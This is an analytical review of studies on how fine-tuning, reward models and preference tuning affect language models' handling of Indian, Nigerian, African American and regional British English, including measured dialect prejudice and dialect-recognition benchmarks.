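If SFT on general examples helps Americans most, SFT on Indian or Nigerian speech might narrow the gap. Srirag and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3 70B on American and Indian games and tested each copy on the same variety. The gap between the two varieties in naming the secret word fell from 16.7 points to 10.9. With the same procedure, GPT-3.5's gap barely changed, going from 18.3 points to 19.1. There were only 52 Indian games for training and validation, half as many as for American English.

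Srirag, Joshi and Eisenstein (2024), in *Predicting the Target Word of Game-playing Conversations using a Low-Rank Dialect Adapter*, compared several kinds of training data for Mistral 7B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B Instruct. They also trained an adapter that pulled the model's representation of an Indian or Nigerian game towards that of an American game with the same secret word, and pushed apart games with different words. The scores are averages over the two models:

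| Fine-tuning | Indian games | Nigerian games |
|---|---|---|
| Games in the same variety | 27.2% | 31.3% |
| American games | 30.3% | 36.1% |
| American games and games in the same variety | 32.2% | 38.9% |
| Both, plus the adapter | 35.7% | 41.9% |

Models fine-tuned on American games scored 44.8% on American games, which leaves gaps of 14.5 points for India and 8.7 for Nigeria. These gaps are close to Mistral SFT's, although the fine-tuning was very different. The similarity would be expected if the games themselves differ in difficulty, but two similar pairs of numbers don't prove that they do.

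American data worked better than data in the players' own variety, perhaps because there was more of it. Combining the two worked better still, and the full method reduced the gaps to 9.1 and 2.9 points. But the paper gives no American score for the models trained on both varieties. If the extra data also helped with American games, the real gaps would be larger than reported. The adapter itself added 3.5 points for India and 3.0 for Nigeria, or about six more correct answers per model in each test. It had few matching games to learn from, because only 11 of the 144 American–Indian pairs and 13 of the 168 American–Nigerian pairs shared a secret word.

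### What remains untested

No one seems to have published a repeat of Ryan and colleagues' comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. If newer base models scored well above 8%, the test would be more informative, because scores would be high enough for a gap to show before SFT.

The cause of the unequal gains is also unknown. In the same study, 13.1% of Tülu 2's SFT data was not in English, and the model improved at reading comprehension in all nine languages tested. A little Indian or Nigerian English in the SFT data might similarly improve performance on those dialects, but Ryan and colleagues didn't measure how much the datasets contained. They also relied on released models that differ in several ways. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) ran the training stages themselves but tested the resulting models on other tasks.

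A repeat of the study would also need better-matched games, in which players from all three countries describe the same secret words. Speakers of each variety could then guess the words from the cut-off transcripts. If American readers also found the Indian games harder, even after someone had carefully rewritten them in SAE, the clues would partly explain the models' lower scores on those games.

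## Reward models and African American English

Preference tuning could disadvantage AAE speakers if reward models give lower scores to text in AAE. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models for this bias. The models had about 2 to 20 billion parameters, and all scored fairly high on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

Each RewardBench example has a prompt and two replies, one of which counts as better. People chose the better reply in some examples, and others rely on the assumption that a strong model's reply is better than a weak one's. A reward model is right when it gives the better reply the higher score, so guessing would be right half the time.

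The researchers removed the examples that contained code, which left 1,843, and used two programs to convert the prompts and replies into AAE. VALUE applied rules to change the grammar, and PhonATe respelt words to match AAE pronunciation. AAE-speaking linguistics students had rated PhonATe's output 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

The study also used 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly tweets in AAE with translations into SAE. These texts aren't replies to anything, so the reward models scored them with an empty prompt.

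### Scoring one example

One RewardBench prompt is "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" The better reply is a polite refusal, and the worse one is "1234". In the AAE version, the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" and the refusal called the PIN "a sensitive piece of information should only be known to deh owner", while "1234" stayed the same.

One of the reward models that scored this example, Matter-7B, is a product of DPO. It has no separate part for scoring. Its score for a reply comes from comparing the model with a reference copy that has not had DPO:

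score = log(probability of the reply after DPO / probability in the reference copy)

A reply that DPO made more probable has a positive score. With invented probabilities, the calculation could go like this:

| Version | Reply | Probability after DPO, relative to reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Refusal | 6 times as high | 1.79 |
| SAE | "1234" | half as high | −0.69 |
| AAE | Refusal | 1.5 times as high | 0.41 |
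| AAE | "1234" | twice as high | 0.69 |

Matter-7B scored the refusal above the other response in SAE but below it in AAE. Mire and colleagues describe the error as a leak of private information, although "1234" can only be a guess.

We can't tell from this example whether the error came from the AAE question or from the damaged refusal. In four of the eight errors the paper prints, the prompt is the same in both versions, so the errors must come from the replies. One of these prompts is to divide 45 by 9. The rules turned the correct reply into "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", removing the "is" that separated the question from its answer, and the reward model scored it lower than the wrong answer, 22.5.

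### Lower accuracy and lower scores

All 17 reward models were less accurate on the AAE version of RewardBench. Average accuracy fell from 78% to 74%, with losses of 1 to 7 points, and the loss was statistically significant for 12 models (McNemar's test, corrected for multiple comparisons). The comparison assumes that the better reply in SAE is still better after conversion to AAE. If the conversion programs spoiled the better reply in a few examples out of a hundred, as they seem to have done in the example about 45 divided by 9, that alone could account for much of the 4-point average loss.

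Mire and colleagues suggest that a shortage of AAE in the preference data may partly explain the reward models' loss of accuracy on AAE texts. They ran a dialect classifier on the public training data of 13 of the models. Each model's data had an average AAE score between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for the human-written AAE texts. The explanation is plausible, but the 13 averages are too close together to show whether models with more AAE in their training data lost less accuracy.

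The other two results concern the scores themselves. The table gives effect sizes, which divide the average difference between the SAE and AAE scores by a measure of how much they vary. A positive number means the SAE text scored higher.

| Texts compared | Range over 17 models | Average |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench replies, SAE and rule-made AAE | 0.44 to 1.03 | 0.68 |
| Replies to an AAE prompt | 0.34 to 0.85 | 0.57 |
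| Replies to an SAE prompt | 0.39 to 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Human-written pairs, no prompt | −0.65 to 0.34 | −0.07 |

On RewardBench, every reward model scored SAE replies higher than replies converted to AAE, even when the prompt was in AAE. Mire and colleagues conclude that reward models steer conversations towards SAE. The preference was nearly as strong for AAE prompts (0.57) as for SAE prompts (0.62), so the prompt's variety made little difference.

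The results on human-written pairs give good reason to doubt that AAE itself was the problem. Nine models gave AAE higher scores on these pairs, six gave SAE higher scores, and two showed no significant difference. Four of the five DPO models tended to score AAE higher, while the average difference between AAE and SAE scores across the 12 non-DPO models was almost exactly zero.

The researchers also correlated each text's score with how strongly the classifier identified it as AAE. On the human-written texts, nine of the 17 models gave lower scores to more AAE-like texts. This is weaker evidence than comparing two versions of the same tweet, because the texts also differ in content.

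The converted replies may have scored low because their spellings look like errors. PhonATe changed "birth" to "buth" and "types" to "tops", and few AAE speakers would type either. The classifier gave the converted replies an average AAE score of only 0.10, up from 0.06 before conversion. A good control would be SAE replies with as many odd spellings. If their scores fell as much as those of the AAE replies, the reward models would be penalising bad spelling in general.

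The human-written texts, however, are unlike what these models normally score. A tweet with no prompt is not an attempt to help anyone, so Mire and colleagues give more weight to RewardBench. The right test would use helpful replies that AAE speakers wrote to real prompts, and the researchers call for such a dataset.

It is also unclear whether reward models should favour AAE replies to AAE prompts. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used SAE. A reward model that matched those speakers' preferences would also favour SAE replies. The loss of accuracy is harder to defend, because nobody benefits when a reward model picks the worse of two answers.

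### Ten more reward models

Yang paired the SAE and AAE versions of each ReDial problem with the same correct answer and had ten reward models score both pairs. The models had 3 to 70 billion parameters and were newer than most of those in *Rejected Dialects*.

Of the eight models with a significant difference, five gave the SAE version a higher score and three the AAE version. Dividing each model's t-statistic by the square root of the number of problems gives effect sizes from −0.31 to 0.42, with an average of 0.07.

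Which variety scored higher also depended on the task. Averaged over the ten reward models, coding problems scored 0.43 higher in SAE, while logic problems scored 0.08 higher in AAE and planning problems 0.14 higher. Maths problems showed no significant difference. Yang states that every reward model changes its preference with the topic, but an average over ten models can't show whether each one does. The models also score on different scales, so a difference of 0.4 is large for one and small for another, and the averages give most weight to the models with the widest range of scores.

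A reward model's bias may also depend on the model it was built from. Ai2, a research institute, built one reward model from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and another from the instruction-tuned version. The first scored SAE questions 0.41 higher than AAE questions, while the second scored AAE questions 0.19 higher. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that pre-training alone doesn't determine the bias.

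Yang also scored single tokens as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Some tokens, such as "lil", occurred only in the AAE texts, and others, such as "Calculate", occurred only in the SAE texts. Nine of the ten models gave higher scores on average to the AAE-only tokens than to the SAE-only tokens.

Yang infers that the bias depends on context and that reward models do not penalise dialect words as such. The test is weak evidence for this because the two groups of tokens differ in more than dialect. Many SAE tokens came from formal maths and logic problems, and a word like "Calculate" would be an unlikely answer to a prompt about the greatest thing ever, whatever the variety of English.

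### How far the two studies conflict

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because preference tuning mostly depends on how a reward model ranks replies to the same prompt. In REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a form of reinforcement learning that Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Aligning to What?*, the assistant writes k replies to a prompt. The algorithm then compares the reward R of each reply with the average reward of the others:

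advantage of reply i = Rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (k − 1)

Suppose two replies to an SAE question have rewards of 3 and 1. Their advantages are +2 and −2, so training makes the first more probable and the second less probable. If asking the question in AAE lowers both rewards by 0.4, they become 2.6 and 0.6, but the advantages are still +2 and −2, so the penalty has no effect on what the assistant learns.

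The differences Yang measured would therefore do little direct harm in this kind of training. They could matter if a developer used reward scores to decide which prompts to keep, because the developer would then be comparing scores across different questions. A reward model does direct harm when the variety of English changes which reply scores higher, and only Mire and colleagues tested that.

The studies conflict on the broader claim that reward models score AAE lower wherever it occurs. Neither found a consistent preference in text written by people. The consistent preference for SAE appeared only in text that programs had converted, so I think nobody has yet shown a general penalty for natural AAE.

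### Prejudice against the speaker

A biased reward model could make an assistant less accurate in AAE or more likely to reply in SAE. It could also affect how the assistant judges people who speak AAE. The method for measuring such prejudice comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, which also appeared in *Nature*.

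They adapted an experiment from sociolinguistics in which people hear recordings in two varieties and rate the speakers. A language model instead receives a tweet inside a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be", without any mention of race. The researchers then compare how probable the model finds adjectives such as "lazy" after the AAE tweet and after its SAE translation. For a trait t, the score is

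association(t) = average of log(probability of t after AAE / probability of t after SAE)

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after an AAE tweet and 0.1% after the SAE version, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69, to the score. A positive score means the model associates the trait more with AAE than with SAE. The 2,019 pairs of tweets also make up most of the human-written texts in *Rejected Dialects*. A second test used AAE and SAE tweets with unrelated meanings.

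Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, the newest being the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The five adjectives GPT-4 linked most strongly with AAE were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

The models also linked AAE with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, they preferred to convict in 68.7% of AAE cases and 62.1% of SAE cases. In invented murder cases, they preferred the death penalty to a life sentence in 27.7% of AAE cases and 22.8% of SAE cases. These prompts differ greatly from how any court would use a model, but the tweets should not have affected the verdict.

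Larger models in the study predicted AAE text better but had stronger hidden prejudice against its speakers. A model could therefore answer every ReDial problem equally well in AAE and standard English and still rate the AAE speaker as less intelligent.

To look for an effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5. They measured how favourable the top five adjectives were on a scale from −2 to 2:

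| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Names African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Contains AAE, with no mention of race | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The change in the first row is significant and the change in the second is not. The researchers conclude that human feedback teaches models to hide prejudice without removing it. They also warn that such training strengthens hidden prejudice, but the small increase they measured was not significant (p = 0.3). GPT-3.5 may also differ from GPT-3 in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

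### Measuring prejudice before and after preference tuning

Barnhart and colleagues avoided that problem by training models themselves. They started with the base version of Llama 3 8B and applied DPO, RLOO and ORPO, a direct method that needs no reference model. All three used Anthropic's public preference data on helpful and harmless replies. They then measured trait associations the same way Hofmann and colleagues had.

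The table gives average association scores for hidden prejudice. The last column is the score for unfavourable traits minus the score for favourable ones, so a higher number means more prejudice against AAE. Llama 3 Instruct, Meta's own assistant, had much more alignment training than the other models.

| Model | Unfavourable traits | Neutral traits | Favourable traits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
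| Llama 3 base | 0.353 | −0.025 | 0.230 | 0.123 |
| With DPO | 0.551 | −0.031 | 0.238 | 0.313 |
| With ORPO | 0.606 | 0.070 | 0.371 | 0.235 |
| With RLOO | 0.426 | 0.003 | 0.281 | 0.145 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 0.152 | −0.146 | −0.029 | 0.181 |

Unlike GPT-4, whose adjectives were uniformly negative, the base model linked AAE with both very bad and very good traits. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that preference tuning barely changed this pattern, but the difference in the last column grew in every case and more than doubled with DPO. For jobs, the corresponding difference (low-prestige minus high-prestige) was 0.10 for the base model and 0.43 after DPO. I would not read much into the smaller changes, but the DPO results look more like an increase in prejudice than no change.

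Even Llama 3 Instruct, whose scores are closest to zero, has a larger difference than the base model. Its lower scores mostly mean that it links traits of every kind less strongly with AAE.

The RLOO run in *Aligning to What?* could have shown whether a reward model passes on its bias, but it is uncertain which reward model guided the training. The main text names OffsetBias-RM-8B, while an appendix names ArmoRM. OffsetBias-RM-8B is one of the 17 reward models that Mire and colleagues tested. In their tests, it lost 5 points of accuracy on AAE and gave SAE higher scores on both the converted and the human-written texts.

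Training with a reward model hardly worked. Over 1,000 replies, the average OffsetBias score fell from −6.84 to −7.10, and the average ArmoRM score rose only from 0.062 to 0.064. Llama 3 Instruct scored −4.74 and 0.095. Because the model barely learned what its reward model rewards, the results are weak evidence about whether it also picks up the reward model's biases. DPO worked better, raising the scores to −6.32 and 0.071, but it uses no reward model, so any added prejudice must come from the preference data or the training procedure.

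For a proper test, researchers would train copies of one SFT model with two reward models that differ only in how they score AAE. They would then have to separately measure accuracy on AAE prompts, the variety of English used in the replies, and prejudice, because any one of these can change without the others.

### Whether earlier SFT makes prejudice harder to shift

Barnhart and colleagues also trained a version of Llama 3 with SFT on 100,000 examples before DPO. Its associations changed less than those of the version without SFT, and the researchers conclude that SFT "calcifies" a model's biases. If so, developers would find it harder to reduce prejudice through preference tuning, since SFT normally comes first.

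However, the two runs differed in more than SFT. They used different optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into changes to the weights. The run with SFT also used twice as many examples per update (the batch size), so it made about half as many updates for the same amount of data. The last two columns give the average change in trait associations after DPO, with its spread:

| Model | SFT first | Optimiser and batch size | Same-meaning tweets | Unrelated tweets |
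|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | No | AdamW, 8 | 0.175 ± 0.031 | −0.026 ± 0.201 |
| Llama 3 | Yes | RMSProp, 16 | 0.053 ± 0.005 | 0.044 ± 0.005 |
| Mistral 7B | No | RMSProp, 16 | 0.044 ± 0.003 | −0.028 ± 0.007 |

Mistral had no extra SFT before DPO but used the same settings as the Llama 3 run with SFT. Its associations changed as little as they did in that run. Barnhart and colleagues take this to mean that Mistral's biases are harder to shift than Llama's. The training settings could also explain the small changes in both runs, and repeating the Llama 3 runs with identical settings would show whether they do.

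They also put AAE into the preference data by using GPT-3.5 Turbo to translate 74,806 of the Anthropic examples into AAE. DPO on these raised the average trait association with AAE by 0.157 on same-meaning tweets and 0.257 on unrelated ones. With half the data in AAE, the increases were 0.106 and 0.143. The researchers suggest that longer training of this kind might shift a model's biases. But the average covers all traits, so an increase can mean a stronger link between AAE and "lazy" as well as "brilliant". To reduce prejudice, training would have to weaken the link with unfavourable traits relative to favourable ones.

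## Training models to understand and write regional English

Adding AAE to the preference data changed which traits Llama 3 associates with AAE speakers, but that doesn't show whether a model understands a variety or can write it. In DiaLLM (July 2026), Painter and colleagues trained models on regional English and tested how well they understood and wrote it at successive stages of training.

### How DiaLLM trains a model

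The researchers continued pre-training Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B-IT, each on about 20 million tokens from the International Corpus of English, in 18 varieties including those of India, Nigeria, Singapore and Jamaica. Real speakers produced this text, but much of it is formal, such as legal proceedings and scripted broadcasts. The researchers chose a version of Gemma that had already had alignment training because the base version did badly in early trials.

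The next stages were supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference tuning, which had a broad and a targeted version. The broad version used SFT on ordinary Standard American English replies, then preference tuning towards general dialect features. The targeted version aimed at Australian, Indian or Northern British English in both stages. For its SFT replies, Multi-VALUE used rules to rewrite the better replies in a public preference dataset.

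Painter and colleagues compared three methods of preference tuning:

- DPO makes the rule-made dialect version of a reply more probable relative to the SAE original.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has the model write several replies to a prompt, here four, and favours those that score above the group's average.
- GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation) does the same, but weights each update by the probability of the whole reply, where GRPO works token by token.

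*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) explains that GRPO compares rewards much as RLOO does, except that GRPO's average includes the reply being scored.

Preference tuning normally favours the more helpful reply. Here it favours the more dialectal one.

### The reward formula

GRPO and GSPO use the same reward:

R = λD + ((1 − λ)/2)C + ((1 − λ)/2)S

D is the dialect score. C and S measure whether the reply keeps the meaning of a reference reply from the SFT data. C comes from COMET, a program for grading translations, and S is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two texts. The researchers rescale the three scores to make them comparable, then set λ to 0.8, which gives D a weight of 0.8 and C and S weights of 0.1 each.

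The dialect score depends on a classifier that estimates, for each grammatical feature i, the probability pᵢ that the reply contains it:

D = log(1 + Σ pᵢ)

The sum covers 20 features for Australian English, 30 for Northern British English, 38 for Indian English and all 135 in broad training. A reply that certainly contains three features and no others scores log 4, or 1.39. One that certainly contains seven and no others scores log 8, or 2.08, so each additional feature adds less than the one before.

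This score can mislead because many small probabilities can add up to a large total. After further pre-training alone, Llama's replies averaged 2.30 over the 135 features, equivalent to about nine features per reply, but a separate count found almost no Indian English markers at that stage. An average probability below 7% per feature is enough to produce a total of nine. The classifier also learned from sentences that Multi-VALUE had rewritten, so a high score may mean only that a reply resembles that program's output.

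### Benchmark scores

The table shows some results from broad training, in per cent. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks in SAE, and VALUE is the same tasks converted to AAE by rules. BBH tests reasoning. The last two rows show results from tests of whether a model can tell British, American and generic English apart.

| Model and test | Original | Further pre-training | SFT | DPO | GRPO | GSPO |
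|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GLUE | 68.4 | 59.1 | 64.0 | 63.6 | 63.9 | 64.3 |
| Qwen, VALUE | 56.1 | 50.3 | 65.6 | 64.8 | 66.2 | 66.0 |
| Llama, GLUE | 52.9 | 46.6 | 49.3 | 49.5 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Llama, VALUE | 43.2 | 38.8 | 43.8 | 44.1 | 43.7 | 42.8 |
| Gemma, GLUE | 62.8 | 50.6 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 |
| Gemma, VALUE | 52.8 | 42.3 | 43.7 | 45.1 | 45.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen, BBH | 70.0 | 55.9 | 53.7 | 74.2 | 73.0 | 73.0 |
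| Llama, BBH | 46.5 | 45.4 | 45.6 | 48.0 | 30.7 | 34.1 |
| Llama, identification | 38.9 | 40.6 | 59.3 | 50.4 | 57.1 | 61.3 |
| Gemma, identification | 59.4 | 35.1 | 26.4 | 13.7 | 34.6 | 27.7 |

If the GLUE and VALUE averages cover the same tasks, the difference between them is the dialect gap for AAE. SFT reduced this gap from 9.7 points to 5.5 for Llama and from 10.0 to 7.1 for Gemma. Qwen scored 12.3 points lower in AAE than in SAE before SFT and 1.6 points higher after it. But only Qwen got much better at AAE. Llama's gap shrank mainly because its SAE score fell, and Gemma got worse in both varieties.

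Preference tuning then changed the gap by at most 1.2 points, which fits Painter and colleagues' conclusion that further pre-training and SFT largely determine benchmark scores. The reasoning scores don't fit that conclusion, because all three preference methods raised Qwen's BBH score by about 20 points and GRPO lowered Llama's by 15. Qwen's gain was similar under all three methods, so it may reflect a change in how Qwen lays out its answers more than in how it reasons.

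Further pre-training itself did a lot of damage, possibly because of the training settings. The paper reports 64,000 updates with a batch size of 512. If each batch held 512 passages of a few hundred tokens, the models went through the same small collection hundreds of times.

In targeted training, DPO lowered the VALUE score of every Qwen and Gemma version, by up to 5.9 points. Llama's score rose under DPO for all three target varieties, although Painter and colleagues call the drop a consistent tendency. On the BESSTIE sentiment test, which uses text in the target varieties, preference tuning never changed Qwen's score by more than half a point. The researchers ran each version with a single random seed, so small differences may be chance.

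### Which replies sounded dialectal

To test writing, Painter and colleagues gave Llama 25 casual prompts, such as a request for a good breakfast. Two native or near-native speakers per variety, who did not know which model had written what, chose the more dialectal reply. The table shows how often they chose the first option in each comparison, leaving out ties:

| Comparison | Australian | Indian | Northern British |
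|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted SFT or ordinary chat version | 48% | 84% | 87% |
| Targeted GRPO or broad GRPO | 34% | 71% | 85% |
| Targeted GRPO or targeted SFT | 46% | 55% | 38% |

Targeted training therefore made a difference that the Indian and British raters could notice. The Australian result is unsurprising because a separate program found a dialect marker in only 3.3% of the Australian replies, compared with 10.0% of the Northern British and 37.7% of the Indian ones. The samples are small. The 71% comes from 30 choices for the targeted reply and 12 for the broad one, with 8 ties excluded.

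Raters noticed little difference when GRPO was added after targeted SFT, calling a tie in 18 to 28 of the 50 judgements per variety. In a forced choice among the three preference methods, Indian and British raters picked DPO about half the time. GRPO came last in all three varieties, even though it had raised the dialect score most. Painter and colleagues conclude that optimising for this score doesn't make replies easier to recognise as dialect.

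That conclusion is plausible, but the forced-choice test is weak evidence for it. The two Indian raters picked the same reply in only 3 of 25 trials, fewer than the 8 or so matches expected from random picking. GRPO also barely changed the reward. Llama's average dialect scores correspond to about 3.9 features per reply after GRPO and 3.7 after SFT. The count of dialect markers is better evidence. GRPO's replies had the fewest markers for Llama and Qwen, though not for Gemma.

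A reply can also sound more dialectal without sounding right. One Northern British reply mentions decisions that "align with me core values", which mixes the casual "me" for "my" with formal corporate language. One Indian reply begins "I am understanding that being late can be frustrating". The raters had to choose the more dialectal reply and were not asked which one they would rather receive.

The language model Phi-4 made the same comparisons and chose targeted GRPO over broad GRPO every time, even for Australian English, where the human raters mostly chose broad GRPO. Developers who want to train on dialect at scale would need a more reliable judge.

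### Training a judge of dialect replies

Li and de Wynter tried to make one by fine-tuning Qwen3 8B to predict whether native speakers had passed or failed a reply on their six-part rubric. The resulting models grade replies and do not write them. SFT on the speakers' verdicts changed accuracy as follows:

| Variety | Before training | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| AAE | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Yorkshire English | 84.2% | 96.0% |
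| Geordie | 64.0% | 62.6% |
| Cornish English | 55.2% | 70.0% |

The AAE and Yorkshire judges probably scored so high because they had learned to pass almost every reply, and nearly all the replies in those varieties were good. A judge that passes everything and is right 91.6% of the time has an F1 of 2 × 0.916 / 1.916, or 95.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. The trained AAE judge scored exactly 95.6, and the Yorkshire judge's F1 of 98.0 matches the same formula.

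The 14.8-point gain for Cornish English reflects more of a real ability to tell good replies from bad ones. Calculations from accuracy and F1 show that the judge's correct rejections rose from about 16% of all test replies to 40%, while its correct passes fell from 39% to 30%. More than half of the gain came from coding, where accuracy rose by 34.7 points. Since most Cornish coding replies were bad, the judge may partly have learned to reject code.

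Li and de Wynter also trained a Cornish judge with DPO and report that its accuracy was 17.3 points lower than the SFT judge's. Compared with the untrained model, accuracy fell only from 55.2% to 52.7%, or by about five replies in a test set of roughly 200. DPO didn't help, but there is little sign that it did harm. They tried it on only one dialect, and the result doesn't show how DPO would affect a model that writes replies.

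Training on examples that language models had written and labelled helped only with dialects the models already handled well. It raised accuracy by 7.5 points for Yorkshire English and lowered it by 9.4 points for Cornish. There still seems to be no substitute for speakers' judgments in the dialects where a judge is most needed.

### Recognising the user's variety

A chatbot that automatically adapts to its users must first identify which variety they are using. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared that January as *MDial*, tested 17 models on this. The researchers had language models write SAE conversations and convert them into eight other national varieties, using changes to vocabulary, spelling and grammar that linguists and other native speakers had checked. Speakers preferred the results to Trans-EnV's versions about 99% of the time. One of Trans-EnV's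 Irish English questions began "Thou have any tips", and Irish annotators called the "thou" archaic.

Claude Opus 4.1 identified the variety of English correctly about 70% of the time when choosing from nine. Qwen3-8B scored about 33%, hardly better than the roughly 31% it would get by answering "British" every time. That baseline is high because many short conversations are valid in several varieties. Canadian English was especially hard. Claude Opus 4.1 recognised it in 33% of cases and labelled it American in 31%.

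Oh and colleagues argue that such mistakes can cause misunderstandings. For example, a British shopper who asks for red pants wants underwear, not trousers. But few requests depend on a word like that, and the study doesn't test whether models that misidentify a variety also misunderstand its speakers.

SFT on about 365,000 examples raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the shortest conversations from 34% to 93%. The training and test conversations came from the same set of rules, so the more useful test is on real text from the International Corpus of English, where a Qwen3-8B trained on 15% of the examples went from 38.9% to 58.3%:

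| Variety | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | 44.1% | 89.7% |
| American | 62.5% | 76.6% |
| Philippine | 57.3% | 70.6% |
| Nigerian | 27.3% | 55.3% |
| Irish | 31.2% | 29.2% |
| Australian | 11.2% | 28.2% |

These figures probably overstate performance on ordinary messages, because the researchers removed texts without dialect markers. The American texts were also letters, while the others were transcripts of conversations, so the difference in format may have made the American texts easier to identify. In Irish texts, the trained model often took "wee" as a sign of Scottish English, although people in both countries use it.

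Recognising a variety and answering in it also turned out to be separate skills. Oh and colleagues found that training Qwen3-8B only to choose the reply that suited a variety generally made it better at naming varieties too, but training it only to name varieties lowered its accuracy at choosing replies by an average of 10.6 points.

### Whether a chatbot should answer in dialect

Painter and colleagues argue that training a model to understand every variety of English solves only half the problem if the model writes in just one. They think speakers should have the option of replies in dialect, but don't assume that everyone wants them.

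Oh and colleagues object to chatbots copying users' grammar. They asked annotators how common each grammatical feature is and whether a chatbot should use it. Depending on the variety, the annotators ruled out up to 90% of eWAVE's features for chatbots. For example, filler "like" is common everywhere, but every annotator rejected it for a model.

Native speakers then compared replies containing all the grammar that users might produce with replies containing only the approved features. Three people judged 100 pairs for each variety:

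| Variety | Preferred restrained reply | No preference | Preferred full dialect grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Nigerian | 91% | 1% | 8% |
| Philippine | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| Australian | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Scottish | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Indian | 53% | 41% | 6% |

On average, speakers preferred the restrained version in 80.65% of pairs and the full version in 4.23%. However, these raters may have been told that a model "generally should not" use nonstandard constructions. That sentence appeared in the instructions for the comparison with Trans-EnV, which the researchers describe as similar to this one. The full version was also easy to beat. One of its Australian replies describes roadside restaurants as "your most best bet for, like, authentic, home-cooked meals".

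The raters also weren't offered an SAE reply. Their answers show that they disliked heavy dialect grammar from a chatbot, but not whether they wanted any dialect at all. A Scottish user might well like "car park" and "colour" but find "youse" embarrassing.

The two groups disagree mainly about grammar and hardly at all about vocabulary and spelling. Multi-VALUE changes only grammar, so DiaLLM's targeted training mostly teaches the kind of feature that the annotators in the other study ruled out for chatbots. Giving users the option would be more attractive if speakers had written the training replies as a helpful assistant would.

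Other evidence suggests that replying in dialect is not always better. Speakers in the ChatGPT study found more stereotyping when GPT-3.5 imitated their variety. In *Finding A Voice* (2025), text chatbots that wrote in AAE did no better than SAE ones, even among AAE speakers. The participants were reading other people's conversations, though, and people might react differently to a chatbot they are using themselves.

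*Answering in the User's Variety* (October 2026) leaves the decision to each variety's speakers and examines how training affects models' replies. Models replied in something close to Standard English whichever variety the user wrote in, but preference tuning favoured matching British spelling over matching stigmatised varieties. The researchers then added preference pairs that rewarded matching the user. These worked only in large amounts and also caused dialect to appear in replies to users who wrote in Standard English.

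A setting that users switch on themselves would avoid some of this. The chatbot would not have to infer which variety of English they write, and a developer could keep the dialect-trained model separate from the one for everybody else.
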